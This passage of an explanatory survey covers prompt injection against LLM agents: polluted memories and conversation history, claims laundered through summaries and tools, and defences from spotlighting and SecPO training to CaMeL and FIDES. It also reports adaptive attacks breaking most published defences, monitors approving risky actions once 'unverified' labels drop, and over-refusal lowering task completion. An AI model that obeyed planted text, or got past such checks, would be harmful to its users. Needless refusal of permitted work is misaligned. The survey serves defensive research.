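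A memory can also mislead a model when the events it records really happened. *MemForm* (2026), another benchmark, includes cases of "scope poisoning", in which an agent draws too broad a rule from its experience. For example, a support agent might merge two tickets without checking that they concern the same request, and happen to be right. If it saves "merge similar tickets" as a policy, it will eventually merge two that should have stayed separate. Fact-checking the stored experience would not reveal the mistake, because the first merge was correct.

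### The model's own replies

In an ordinary chat, the software normally sends the whole conversation, including the model's own replies, back to the model automatically at each turn. For the comparison that GPT-5 judged, Huang and colleagues took real conversations and had four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, write the next answer with different amounts of history.

In Huang and colleagues' main tests, removing the earlier replies from a conversation while keeping the user's messages made a model's answers slightly worse but about equally on topic. Replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary often produced better answers than the full history. The replies in these tests came from the original conversation logs, so a different model had written most of them. When the researchers repeated the test with each model's own replies, the models often answered about as well without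 the replies as with them.

Claude Haiku 4.5 classified 729 GPT-5.2 answers from 150 conversations and judged 104 of them (14.3%) to be polluted, meaning that GPT-5.2's earlier replies had misled it. Those 104 answers came from 59 conversations.

| Category | Answers | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Intent override | 39 | The model kept to an earlier approach after the user had asked for something else |
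| Code carryover | 30 | It reused incorrect code or the wrong programming language |
| Factual hallucination carryover | 27 | It repeated a false fact from an earlier reply |
| Reasoning trace carryover | 6 | It repeated or exaggerated an earlier pattern of reasoning |
| Formula carryover | 1 | It misapplied a formula from an earlier reply |

The categories add up to 103, one short of the total. The 14.3% figure is a rough estimate because a language model, Haiku, did the classification. Huang and colleagues reviewed a subset of the flagged answers, which would catch false alarms but not cases Haiku missed.

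Long contexts can degrade a model's answers regardless of their content, so Huang and colleagues tested whether length was the cause. For the three largest categories, they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and generated the answers again. All 96 cases of pollution disappeared. This rules out length as a sufficient cause, but it is weaker evidence about other causes than it seems. The model could hardly repeat a false fact from a reply that had been removed, and some of the flagged answers might also have been free of pollution if regenerated with the original history.

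One of the new answers apologised for the "unrelated garbage text" in "my earlier replies". GPT-5.2 had not written that text, but apparently treated it as its own because it appeared where the model's replies go. Agent data injection exploits a similar tendency to judge where text came from by its apparent position.

Let U now stand for the user's messages and A for the assistant's replies, instead of untrusted text and the agent's action. The inequality from *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* is then:

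p(correct | U, A) < p(correct | U)

It holds only if U contains everything needed for a correct answer. Suppose a user asks for references and then writes that the second one doesn't work. The user's messages don't include that reference, so a model without its earlier replies can't fix it.

The authors tested conversations that depended on earlier replies to different degrees.

| Test | Where the necessary information is | Full history | Replies removed |
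|---|---|---|---|
| Database questions revealed piece by piece (GPT-5.4 mini) | the user's messages | 56.1% | 69.2% |
| Maths and coding with a simulated user (GPT-5.4) | mostly the user's messages, with partial work in the replies | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| Telephone support with diagnostic tools (GPT-5.4) | tool results recorded on the assistant's side | 68.4% | 0% |

The middle difference is only two problems out of 40. The zero score is much better supported, since all three models tested got it in all 170 scored runs. Removing the assistant's side of the conversation also removed every tool result, so the agent repeated the same lookups until it ran out of steps. A coding agent would have the same problem without the record of which files it has read and which commands it has run.

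Even when the inequality holds, most of what the model wrote earlier may be harmless. The researchers took 111 passages from the assistant's side of 30 conversations and regenerated the final answer with and without each one. The average passage made almost no difference. Sixteen raised or lowered accuracy by at least 25 percentage points, compared with about nine expected by chance. Ideally, software would remove only the few bad passages, but the paper's method can't do this reliably. It discards nearly everything on the assistant's side and rebuilds the task from the user's messages.

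### How a claim gains authority in transit

Summaries are a common way to shorten a history, but they can make a claim look better supported than it was. A comment that says "I think the maintainers approved this package, but I haven't checked" may become "the maintainers approved this package", which misleads the reader by leaving out the commenter's uncertainty.

*Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) studies "verification-status laundering", in which a claim loses the label marking it as unverified. The paper tests monitors that decide whether to approve a risky action accompanied by a claim of authorisation. Monitors that had respected the label approved more often when it was missing, although the action and the claim were the same. Ordinary summarisers and memory compressors weakened or dropped the label without any attacker involved. When told to distrust unverified claims, some monitors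 did so, some refused too much, and others went on approving.

Faithful summaries also preserve mistakes. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* tested a summariser told to preserve content and not to look for errors. None of its 340 summaries flagged an error by the assistant, and on the database questions the model did no better with the summaries than with the full history. Huang and colleagues got good results from one-sentence summaries, but probably because a single sentence leaves out most of a reply, including its mistakes. The tests also measured different things. Huang and colleagues measured a judge's preference, while the database test measured correct answers.

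*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that unsupported claims changed as they passed through chains of five agents. The agents made fewer unsupported additions when each claim came with a record of its source and support. In the simulated social network of *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), an honest agent that accepts a fabricated claim can publish an article supporting it, and another agent may later find that article in its search results. The article then looks like a second, independent source for the claim, but it only repeats the first.

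### Does a tool's answer count as evidence?

A claim can also gain authority because a tool returned it. In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that common agent designs make this unavoidable. They define a claim's *warrant* as the observations behind it and the valid inferences connecting it to them. A step increases warrant only if it adds new observations or new, externally validated rules of inference. "Semantic laundering" occurs when a weakly supported claim passes through a tool or another model and is then treated as well supported, although nothing has increased its warrant.

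Their argument rests on three assumptions about an agent's software:

1. It treats the agent's statements and the tools' outputs as the same kind of thing.
2. It accepts whatever a tool returns as an observation, whatever the tool does.
3. It gives each claim a status, such as fit to assert or only conditional, and text written by a language model can affect that status.

Suppose the bug-fixing agent states that its install command is safe. It then calls a tool named "risk expert", which passes the question to a second language model, and that model replies that the risk is low. The reply counts as an observation under the second assumption, and can raise the status of the agent's original claim under the third. The claim now rests on the second model's opinion, though neither model has inspected the package. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that circular justification is inevitable in such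 a design and that a better second model would not help. They also conclude that LLM judges are "structurally unsound" when the software does not distinguish their verdicts from the claims they judge.

The example is convincing, and many agents do work this way, but it shows only that the design *allows* circular justification. The theorem's name, "Inevitable Self-Licensing", suggests a stronger result. If the tool looks up the package in a database of known security flaws, the lookup adds an observation, so by the paper's own definition it increases warrant and launders nothing. Romanchuk and Bondar accept this. They call such a tool an "observer", and distinguish it from a "computation", which transforms existing observations, and a "generator", which produces new claims. The theorem therefore shows only that software without these labels can't later distinguish a claim based on a lookup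 from one based on an opinion, which is still a serious defect in a system that has to justify its actions.

The labels are hard to apply to tools that mix the categories. Suppose the second model installs the package in an isolated environment, runs the project's tests and reports that they passed. The test run is a new observation, so it should add warrant. But a language model wrote the report, and the paper treats language-model output as generator output, which "cannot serve as observation". Taken literally, this rule discards a real test result because a model reported it. The paper's principle that interpretation doesn't automatically preserve warrant fits this case better. The model may have misread the results, and the software can guard against that by also passing on the raw test output.

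Observer tools can also make unverified claims look like observed facts. A GitHub query can accurately return a stranger's comment, but that is no evidence that the comment is true. The paper's sample code counts an observation as strong only if it is marked "confirmed", so the criteria for that mark matter a lot. A genuine check can also answer the wrong question, such as whether a package exists when the agent needs to know whether it is safe.

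The hardest case for the paper's conclusion is a second model that makes no new observation and simply rereads the command. Its verdict can still be evidence if it is right often enough. Say 90% of the commands an agent proposes are safe, and the second model passes 95% of the safe ones and 20% of the harmful ones. The chance that a command it passes is safe is

0.90 × 0.95 / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20) ≈ 97.7%

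The check has cut the chance of harm from 10% to about 2.3%, and a better model would cut it further. Romanchuk and Bondar rule this out by definition, because they deny that the quality of a model's reasoning can supply warrant. But the error rates come from observing how the model performs on commands whose safety is already known, much as an engineer calibrates a sensor, so nobody has to take its reasoning on trust.

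As with any evaluator, a second model helps less if the same text misleads both models. If the second model then also passes 95% of harmful commands, the check adds nothing. Romanchuk and Bondar's warning about models vouching for each other is right in that case, but we can't know how often it happens without measuring it.

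## Teaching a model which text it may obey

A bug-fixing agent has to read what strangers write in the issue thread, but it doesn't have to follow their instructions. Developers try to teach models this difference through prompts, training and changes to the architecture. They also filter the input to catch planted instructions before the model reads them. These methods can make an attack much less likely to succeed, but the measured reduction depends on the attacker and on how careful the test was.

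### Marking and ranking text

The easiest method to apply, spotlighting, changes only the prompt. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as marking untrusted text with delimiters or encodings. With delimiters, the software puts a marker before and after the issue thread, and the developer tells the model to treat everything in between as data. With an encoding, the software rewrites the thread in a form that the model can decode but that looks nothing like the developer's instructions. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both methods still rely on the model to respect the marking.

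The instruction hierarchy moves the rule into training. It ranks the sources of text, typically with the developer's standing instructions first, the user's request second and tool results last. Developers train the model on examples where these sources conflict, so that it learns to follow the higher-ranked one. The model may still follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits the user's request. This is useful because issue threads often contain legitimate instructions, such as the steps for reproducing a bug.

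The difficulty is deciding what fits, which *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) considers an open problem. The paper warns against confusing relevance to the task with permission from the user. A package may be relevant to a bug even though the user never agreed to install it. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) notes that an attacking model trained by trial and error succeeded against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, despite their built-in hierarchies.

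### Separate channels for instructions and data

StruQ sets a simpler rule, which is to ignore every instruction in the data. Chat software already labels the messages it sends to a model and joins them into one sequence, separated by reserved markers. StruQ adds a label for untrusted data. Well-written software prevents text inside a message from producing a real marker, but an attacker can still write an imitation that the model may mistake for one. The model has to learn to ignore instructions under the new label, so developers fine-tune it (train it further) on simulated attacks.

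SecAlign and its successor, Meta-SecAlign, do this with pairs of answers. To make a training example for Meta-SecAlign, developers take a request with some accompanying data and insert an unrelated request at the beginning or end of the data. The undefended model then answers each request separately. Training makes the answer to the original request, y_w, more likely relative to the answer to the inserted one, y_l. The method is called direct preference optimisation (DPO), and it minimises

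L = −log σ(m)

m = β log [π_θ(y_w | x_inj) / π_u(y_w | x_inj)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x_inj) / π_u(y_l | x_inj)]

Here π_θ and π_u are the probabilities that the model in training and the undefended model, respectively, assign to an answer. x_inj is the input with the insertion, β is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

### Filters in front of the model

A filter is a classifier that checks outside text before it reaches the model and flags or removes planted instructions. The probe that scans tool outputs in Anthropic's auto mode is one example.

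It makes sense to catch an injection early, because injected text stays in the context and the agent rereads it before every later action. Wen and colleagues measured how timing affects attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which agents handle simulated email, banking and travel tasks. In four-step tasks, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the injected text arrived at the first step, 15.4% at the second and 5.9% at the third.

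Filters vary widely in how many injections they catch. In tests by Zhang, Huang and Gu (*Origin Is All You Need*, 2026), PromptGuard missed 28% to 54% of injections, depending on the dataset, while PromptLocate missed 0% to 8%.

Injection detectors also raise false alarms. Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, point out that many detectors flag anything that looks like an instruction, such as a professor's email about how to submit homework. Real injections are rare on ordinary web pages; Khodayari and colleagues found them on about eight pages in a million. At that rate, a filter with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 10,000 harmless pages for every eight that contain an injection.

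Some newer filters are designed to predict whether an injection would work. *BASIS* (2026) separates whether an injection is present from whether it affects the model. Kang and colleagues have the agent's model list the instructions it is about to follow, and software traces each one to its source. If an instruction came from untrusted text, the software either alerts the user or masks the passage and runs the model again. On a set of web tasks, the method cut the success rate of an adaptive attack from 100% to 8.5% for one model and from 72.6% to 10.9% for another. Like other filters for planted commands, it can't catch forged data of the kind Choi and colleagues used.

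### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Developers usually test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks, but real attackers can study the defence and revise their text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who did this. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection. The attacks came from automated search, reinforcement learning, gradient-based methods and a contest with more than 500 participants. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

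Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching did especially badly. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the built-in fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defenses. Contestants found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with these prompts and without them. They describe spotlighting as marking the trusted text, so they may have tested a different version from the one Wen and colleagues describe.

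The study used different benchmarks for different defences, so its figures can't be used to rank them. It also gave attackers large computing budgets, because it was designed to find out whether anyone could break a defence rather than how much that would cost. But cost is unlikely to deter many attackers. Chen and colleagues rebuilt the search attack with cheaper models and estimate that 800 attempts on each of 80 AgentDojo tasks cost less than $200 in total.

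*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the highest attack success rate, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against the defences that did best on fixed attacks, which included Meta-SecAlign and the filter PIGuard.

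### SecPO and training on stronger attacks

Chen and colleagues blame two weaknesses in Meta-SecAlign, its training objective and the feeble attacks it trains on. The DPO formula compares the model in training with the undefended model reading the same injected text. The undefended model often obeys that text, so it sets a low standard. SecPO changes only what the undefended model reads:

m = β log [π_θ(y_w | x_inj) / π_u(y_w | x_clean)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x_inj) / π_u(y_l | x_clean)]

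x_clean is the same input without the insertion. An ideal model would respond to the injected input exactly as the undefended model responds to the clean one. Developers can calculate that response during training because they made the injection themselves.

Each training example's effect on the model is proportional to σ(−m), so it shrinks as m grows. Suppose the undefended model gives the wrong answer a log-probability 50 units higher than the right answer's when the injection is present, and 30 units lower when it is absent. Suppose also that a half-trained model gives the two answers equal probability when the injection is present. With β at 0.1, the value the researchers used, DPO gives m = 5 and an effect of less than 1% of the maximum, so it has almost stopped correcting the model even though the wrong answer is still as likely as the right one. SecPO gives m = −3 and an effect of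 95% of the maximum.

The researchers also replaced the fixed attacks with adversarial training. For each training example, another model proposes eight injections, a judge scores how well each one works on the latest version of the model being trained, and the best one guides the next round. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the model trains on the strongest injection. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They then reused the saved injections to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B.

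| Test of Qwen3.6-27B | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, AgentDojo, adaptive search with 800 attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| Attack success, SEP (short instruction tasks), same search | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Attack success, DTaP (complex agent tasks), fixed strong attacks | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
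| Ordinary tasks completed, AgentDojo | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
| Mean score on six general benchmarks | 88.9% | 88.4% | 89.1% |

Both changes helped. On SEP, stronger attacks alone lowered Meta-SecAlign's 93.7% to 60.9%, and the new objective lowered it to 13.3%. The 8.8% on AgentDojo is seven tasks out of 80, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 17%.

This is a large improvement over Meta-SecAlign, with no visible loss in ordinary performance. The attacks that still work tend to present an unauthorised action as a necessary part of the user's task. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks on DTaP, the agent also finished what the user had asked for, so a user who checked only that the task was done would not have noticed the attack.

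SecPO relies on the software to tell the model which text is untrusted. The researchers tested it with the models' reasoning turned off, and they acknowledge that it doesn't address misleading facts, such as a false bug report.

### A built-in signal of origin

Zhang, Huang and Gu argue that this kind of training leaves the root cause in place. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, has no built-in way to represent where a token came from. Their Provenance-Aware Transformer adds one. The software gives every token an origin number r, which is 0 for the developer's instructions, 1 for the model's own text, 2 for the user and other trusted sources, and 3 for untrusted text. The model then adds a learned vector for the origin to the token's usual vector:

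x_i = E_tok[t_i] + α E_org[r_i]

The learned scale α helps keep the signal from fading as it passes through the network. A second change affects attention, the step that determines how much the model draws on each earlier token j when it processes token i. The attention score becomes

a_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d + B[r_i, r_j]

The first term is the ordinary score, which depends on content. B is a table of 16 learned numbers. At the start of the second training stage, they are all zero except those that apply when the model's own text or trusted text attends to untrusted text, which are set to a large penalty, −δ. The model converts scores into weights with an exponential function, so the penalty multiplies a token's raw weight by e^(−δ). If δ were 5, the raw weight would fall to 0.7% of its former value.

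The model trains in two stages, first on ordinary tasks with the origin numbers in place, and then on 60,200 examples that teach it to ignore untrusted text. About 24,000 of those examples contain an injection. The results below are for LLaMA-3-8B. The middle column shows a version fine-tuned without the origin signal.

| Test of LLaMA-3-8B | Undefended | Fine-tuning only | With origin signal |
|---|---|---|---|
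| Attack success, held-out SEP examples | 32.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Attack success, PI-Attack | 21.3% | 2.3% | 0.03% |
| Attack success, DataSentinel | 24.1% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Attack success, Math-Tutor | 17.2% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Attack success, gradient attack with access to the weights | 50.7% | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| How often a judge preferred its answers to the undefended model's | – | 58.1% | 48.8% |

The origin signal made little difference on examples like those in training but helped on unfamiliar ones. Most of the protection comes from B. Setting B to zero in the finished model raised attack success to 72.0% on SEP and 89.7% on DataSentinel, higher than with no defence.

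The labels make these tests easier than real use. In the training data and the held-out SEP examples, only the planted sentence is labelled untrusted, and the document around it is labelled trusted. Strangers write issue threads, and software that fetches one can't tell which sentence is an attack, so it would have to label the whole thread untrusted. Zhang, Huang and Gu accept that the model would then suppress the useful parts too. They suggest finer labels, but didn't test the model as an agent. They also call B an architectural guarantee, which is too strong. Their adaptive attacks were gradient-based, a method that Nasr and colleagues consider unreliable, so nobody knows how well the design would resist automated search or skilled human attackers.

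### Why a low rate is not a guarantee

To guarantee safety, a model would have to respond the same way with and without the planted text, for every text an attacker could write. Training only reduces the average error on the texts developers sampled, while an attacker searches for the worst case. The best of 240 attempts is closer to the worst case than a fixed template is, but it is still a sample. The origin signal has a related limit, because a finite penalty leaves the untrusted text some influence and an infinite one would stop the agent from reading the bug report at all.

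Worst-case performance also declines as attackers improve. Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used teams of AI agents that shared notes while searching for attacks on four Gemini models and three open-weight models. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents tried to make the model issue a tool call unrelated to the user's request. The call was often harmless, so a model couldn't resist the attacks just by recognising danger.

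Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant model, holding out in 87 scenarios when the attackers had 150 queries and in 66 when they had 320. With 320 queries, each of the open-weight models held out in only one scenario. Those figures come from tests in which Argon was also the attacker. When weaker Gemini models attacked Argon with 150 queries, they failed in all 100 scenarios, and a developer who saw only those results might have thought the problem was solved.

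Google's defences outside the model were off in these tests, and few real attackers can query a target hundreds of times. Still, Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks carried over from the Gray Swan contest succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models. These models had learned to resist known attacks, so the result is only weak evidence that they would resist new ones.

### Errors in measuring a defence

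Attack success rates can also be wrong because researchers count attacks that were never delivered. Shaw audited a benchmark in which 39 of 43 attacks never reached the agent. The test software could place an attack only if the description of its location matched one of four fixed phrases. Otherwise, it ran the scenario without the attack, gave no warning, and still counted it as an attack. These attacks couldn't succeed, so they looked like successes for the defence.

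Suppose a test has 100 attacks, of which 40 are never delivered and 6 succeed. The apparent success rate is 6%, but the rate among attacks that reached the agent is

6 / (100 − 40) = 10%

Similarly, a weak agent can look secure because it can't operate the tools it would need to carry out the attacker's request. One small coding model in Shaw's study failed all ten simple tool tasks, so he called its security "unmeasurable" instead of giving it credit for a low attack rate. In the example above, suppose the agent lacked the skill to do what the attacker wanted in 30 of the 60 delivered attacks. Then 6 of the 30 attacks it could have carried out succeeded, or 20%. If a developer later switched to a more capable model, more attacks could succeed.

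Mistakes can also exaggerate the danger, as most of those Shaw measured did. The benchmark Shaw audited had reported a 62.8% attack success rate for the small model Llama 3.1 8B. In Shaw's corrected test, none of the 43 attacks succeeded, even though the model had read the injected text in 41 of them. Chen and colleagues found a cruder error in SEP, which counts an attack as successful if a particular word appears in the answer. When they checked 1,024 answers by hand, they found 67 false successes, often because the word was part of a longer one, as "cat" is in "indicate".

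Many tests are also too small to compare defences. Against a leading model with no defence, one of Shaw's 43 attacks succeeded. With a defence that restricted the available tools, none did, but that could easily be chance. He calculates that even a drop in the attack success rate from 60% to 35% would take 62 attacks per condition to detect reliably. His study has one author and uses only fixed attacks, so finding no successful attacks isn't evidence that a model is safe.

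An attack rate also means little without a measure of ordinary performance, since an agent can avoid every attack by refusing every request. When Zhang, Huang and Gu skipped the first training stage, attack success hardly changed, but the judge preferred the model's answers only 28.7% of the time instead of 48.8%. Claude Opus 5 has some of the lowest published attack rates, but it completed 70.0% of ordinary tasks on AgentDyn, a benchmark where agents must change plans in response to what they read, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5. Chen and colleagues suspect that excessive refusals explain much of the gap.

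### When layers help

An imperfect filter is clearly useful against an attacker who plants one text and waits, even if a persistent attacker will eventually get through. In the earlier example, an average of 20 out of 10,000 agents obeyed a planted text. A filter that catches 90% of such texts would reduce that average to two, provided that its chance of catching a text doesn't depend on whether the model would have obeyed it.

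An attacker who can revise the text is harder to stop. For a filter followed by a model,

P(attack succeeds) = P(filter misses it) × P(model obeys, given that the filter missed it)

Layers of defense, like an agent and its evaluator, need to fail on different inputs. If the filter misses 10% of attacks and the model obeys 10% of those, 1% succeed. But an attacker who can test texts against both will look for one that gets past both, so the model may obey a larger share of what the filter misses. If it obeys 60%, 6% of attacks succeed, and if it obeys all of them, the model's training adds no protection beyond the filter.

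Even then, a second layer mostly delays attackers. Against Qwen3.6-27B, SecPO raised the average cost of a successful AgentDojo attack from $5.92 to $34.90 and the average number of queries from 109 to 227. The added cost won't deter a serious attacker, but each failed attempt gives the defender another chance to notice the attack.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues for combining detection methods that work by independent mechanisms, so that an attacker has to evade all of them at once. It observes that defences that survive adaptive attacks tend to use something the attacker can't easily change, such as the record of where a text came from. Two language models reading the same comment are therefore a poor combination, because they work in similar ways and both rely on text the attacker can change.

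An attacker can't persuade ordinary code to ignore its rules. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups against an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from models. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked each response before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This was a favourable case because the developers knew the secrets and could program the filter to look for them, whereas nobody can list every harmful command that a coding agent might run.

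Conventional software can fail too. Chen and colleagues point to failures of sandboxes (isolated environments) that people had believed were secure, and they argue for using both robust models and outside controls. For an agent with tools, those controls have to limit what it can do after the text has misled it.

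## Separating untrusted data from the power to act

An agent that reads untrusted text and can use powerful tools can do harm whenever its training and filters fail. Some developers therefore assume that the text will sometimes mislead the model, and design the surrounding software to limit the resulting harm.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to computer security in the 1970s. Under Biba's integrity model, a program that reads low-integrity data drops to the level of that data and may no longer change anything above it. A reference monitor is a small piece of code that checks every access to a resource and that other programs can't bypass or alter. When these ideas are applied to an agent, ordinary code sits between the model and its tools and refuses important actions that untrusted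 text could have influenced.

### A model that reads and a model that acts

Willison proposed the simplest version of this separation, the dual-LLM pattern, in April 2023. A *privileged* model has the tools but never sees untrusted text, which is read instead by a *quarantined* model with no tools. Ordinary software passes material between them.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to "send Bob the file named in the meeting notes". Everyone invited to the meeting can edit the notes, so they are untrusted. They also list the participants' email addresses. The assistant works as follows:

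1. The privileged model reads the request and asks for the notes.
2. The software fetches the notes and stores them in a variable. It tells the privileged model the variable's name but not its contents.
3. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to find Bob's address and the name of the file. The software stores both answers in new variables.
4. The privileged model calls the email tool using the variables' names, and the software fills in the contents just before the call runs.

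The notes might contain an instruction to forward the user's whole mailbox. The quarantined model may follow it, but that model can't send email, and the privileged model never sees the instruction. The pattern protects the choice of tool, but the attacker can still change the values in the variables passed to it. If the notes give the attacker's address as Bob's, the assistant sends the file to the attacker.

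### A program written before anything is read

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), adds protection for those values. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal for checking CaMeL's plans before they run, describes its parts. The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes the whole task as a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the request about Bob, the program might look like this:

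```
notes   = get_notes("latest meeting")
address = ask_reader(notes, "What is Bob's email address?")
name    = ask_reader(notes, "Which file did Bob ask for?")
file    = get_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

An interpreter runs the program line by line and tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a function written in ordinary code that checks the tags and allows or refuses the call.

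The policies matter as much as the separation. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL with policy checks turned off, in which 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. In two other successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that looped through the file's instructions and called a matching tool for each one. This let the file's contents determine which tools were called, which the dual-LLM pattern is supposed to prevent.

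### Labelling each value

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, which labels data by source and sensitivity and checks the labels before each action. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the rules in detail for FIDES, a system from Microsoft. In its simplest form, every value is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a tool's result is trusted only if everything that went into it is trusted:

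label(result) = label(call) ⊔ label(argument 1) ⊔ … ⊔ label(argument n) ⊔ label(data the tool read)

The symbol ⊔, called a join, combines labels. T ⊔ T is T, and a join that includes any U is U. Applied to the program above, the rule gives these labels:

| Value | What went into it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to send an email | the user's request (T) | T |
| `notes` | a document that others can edit (U) | U |
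| `address` | the question (T) and `notes` (U) | U |
| `name` | the question (T) and `notes` (U) | U |
| `file` | `name` (U) and the user's own storage (T) | U |

A sensible policy for email requires a trusted decision to send and a trusted recipient, but allows untrusted content, because people often forward things that others wrote. Here the decision to send is trusted but the recipient, `address`, is not, so the policy blocks the call. It would block the call even if the notes gave Bob's real address, because the check depends only on where the address came from. The user can approve the address by hand, or the program can get a trusted address by looking Bob up in the user's contacts.

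With that change, an attacker who edits the notes can still choose the file. A second set of labels, for confidentiality, limits the damage. Each value carries the set of people who may read it, and a result computed from two values may go only to people in both sets. Suppose the attacker replaces the name of the agenda with that of a salary spreadsheet. The user, Bob and Carol may read the notes, but only the user and Dana may read the spreadsheet:

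{user, Bob, Carol} ∩ {user, Dana} = {user}

Bob isn't in the resulting set, so this time the policy stops the attachment.

Unlike CaMeL, FIDES uses a planner that chooses one step at a time and receives any result whose label is no worse than that of its current context. The software hides the rest in variables. In a list of bank transactions, for example, the planner might receive the amounts and dates but not the descriptions, which strangers can write. The planner can open a variable if necessary, but its context then becomes untrusted, which may rule out later actions.

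The planner can also query a quarantined model and restrict the form of its answer. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting request among three emails, the planner needs only a yes or no on whether there is one. That answer carries one bit, which is too little to contain a planted command, so a policy can let the planner act on it. A quarantined model then extracts the details into a variable for the calendar tool. However, one bit can still do harm. An attacker who sends a fake invoice, for example, may need only a false "yes" when the planner checks whether it is genuine.

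### What still gets through

If Bob is allowed to read both the agenda and an old draft contract, an attacker can make the assistant send him the contract instead, and no label will stop it. The policies limit who receives a file and what kind of source chose the recipient, but they don't check that the file is the right one.

False text causes the same problem. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a summary of three emails, one of which contains an instruction for the quarantined model to write an empty summary. The planner never receives the instruction and sends the summary as planned. A stricter policy could also require trusted content, but the agent could never send a summary of an outside email under that policy. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers put such text-to-text harms outside its goals. A false summary can still lead to a harmful action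 if a person believes and acts on it.

Forged data of the kind that Choi and colleagues studied also gets past some of these defences. CaMeL in its normal mode cut the attack success rate from 49.1% to 23.1%. IsolateGPT, which plans before it acts, cut it only to 40.7%, because a forged value can do harm without changing the plan. Only CaMeL's strict mode stopped every attack, but it also completed far fewer tasks.

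An agent's actions can also leak secrets. If an agent visits a web page only when a private value is above some threshold, the page's owner learns something about the value from the visit, even though the agent never sent it. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two leaks of this kind in their own system. Costa and colleagues chose a guarantee that covers only direct copying of data, because a stricter one would forbid almost every outgoing call once the agent had read anything private.

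All of these protections depend on correct labels. The software normally labels whatever the user enters as trusted, so an attacker can get text labeled as trusted by persuading the user to paste it in.

### Results on AgentDojo

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers report that with OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completes 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded.

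The loss can be much larger with a different model. Hu and colleagues ran CaMeL on Gemini 2.5 Flash and found that it completed 30.9% of tasks, compared with 61.9% for the undefended agent. They gave CaMeL three attempts at writing a program instead of ten, but they put the original paper's figure for this model at only about 35%. The planning model has a difficult task because it has to write a program for data it hasn't seen.

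The table below shows results for FIDES on GPT-4o. The completion rates, measured without attacks, are unweighted averages of the rates Costa and colleagues give for AgentDojo's four environments. The attack counts leave out cases that Costa and colleagues judged harmless or wrongly scored.

| Planner | Tasks completed, no policy checks | Tasks completed, with checks | Successful attacks, no checks | Successful attacks, with checks |
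|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 84.3% | 41.9% | 152 | 0 |
| Variables only | 46.5% | 45.9% | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES | 60.6% | 50.0% | 21 | 0 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner (50.0% versus 41.9%) when both have the same policy checks. A developer deciding whether to adopt FIDES would care more about the drop from 84.3% to 50.0%. A stronger model helps considerably. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES led the basic planner by 16 points with checks on and trailed it by only 6.3 points with checks off.

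The zeros in the last column also need qualification. AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A real developer has no such list of where attacks will arrive. The researchers also excluded some attacks, including those that their policies allowed, such as sending a Slack message that contained no link and leaked nothing, and those that only changed text.

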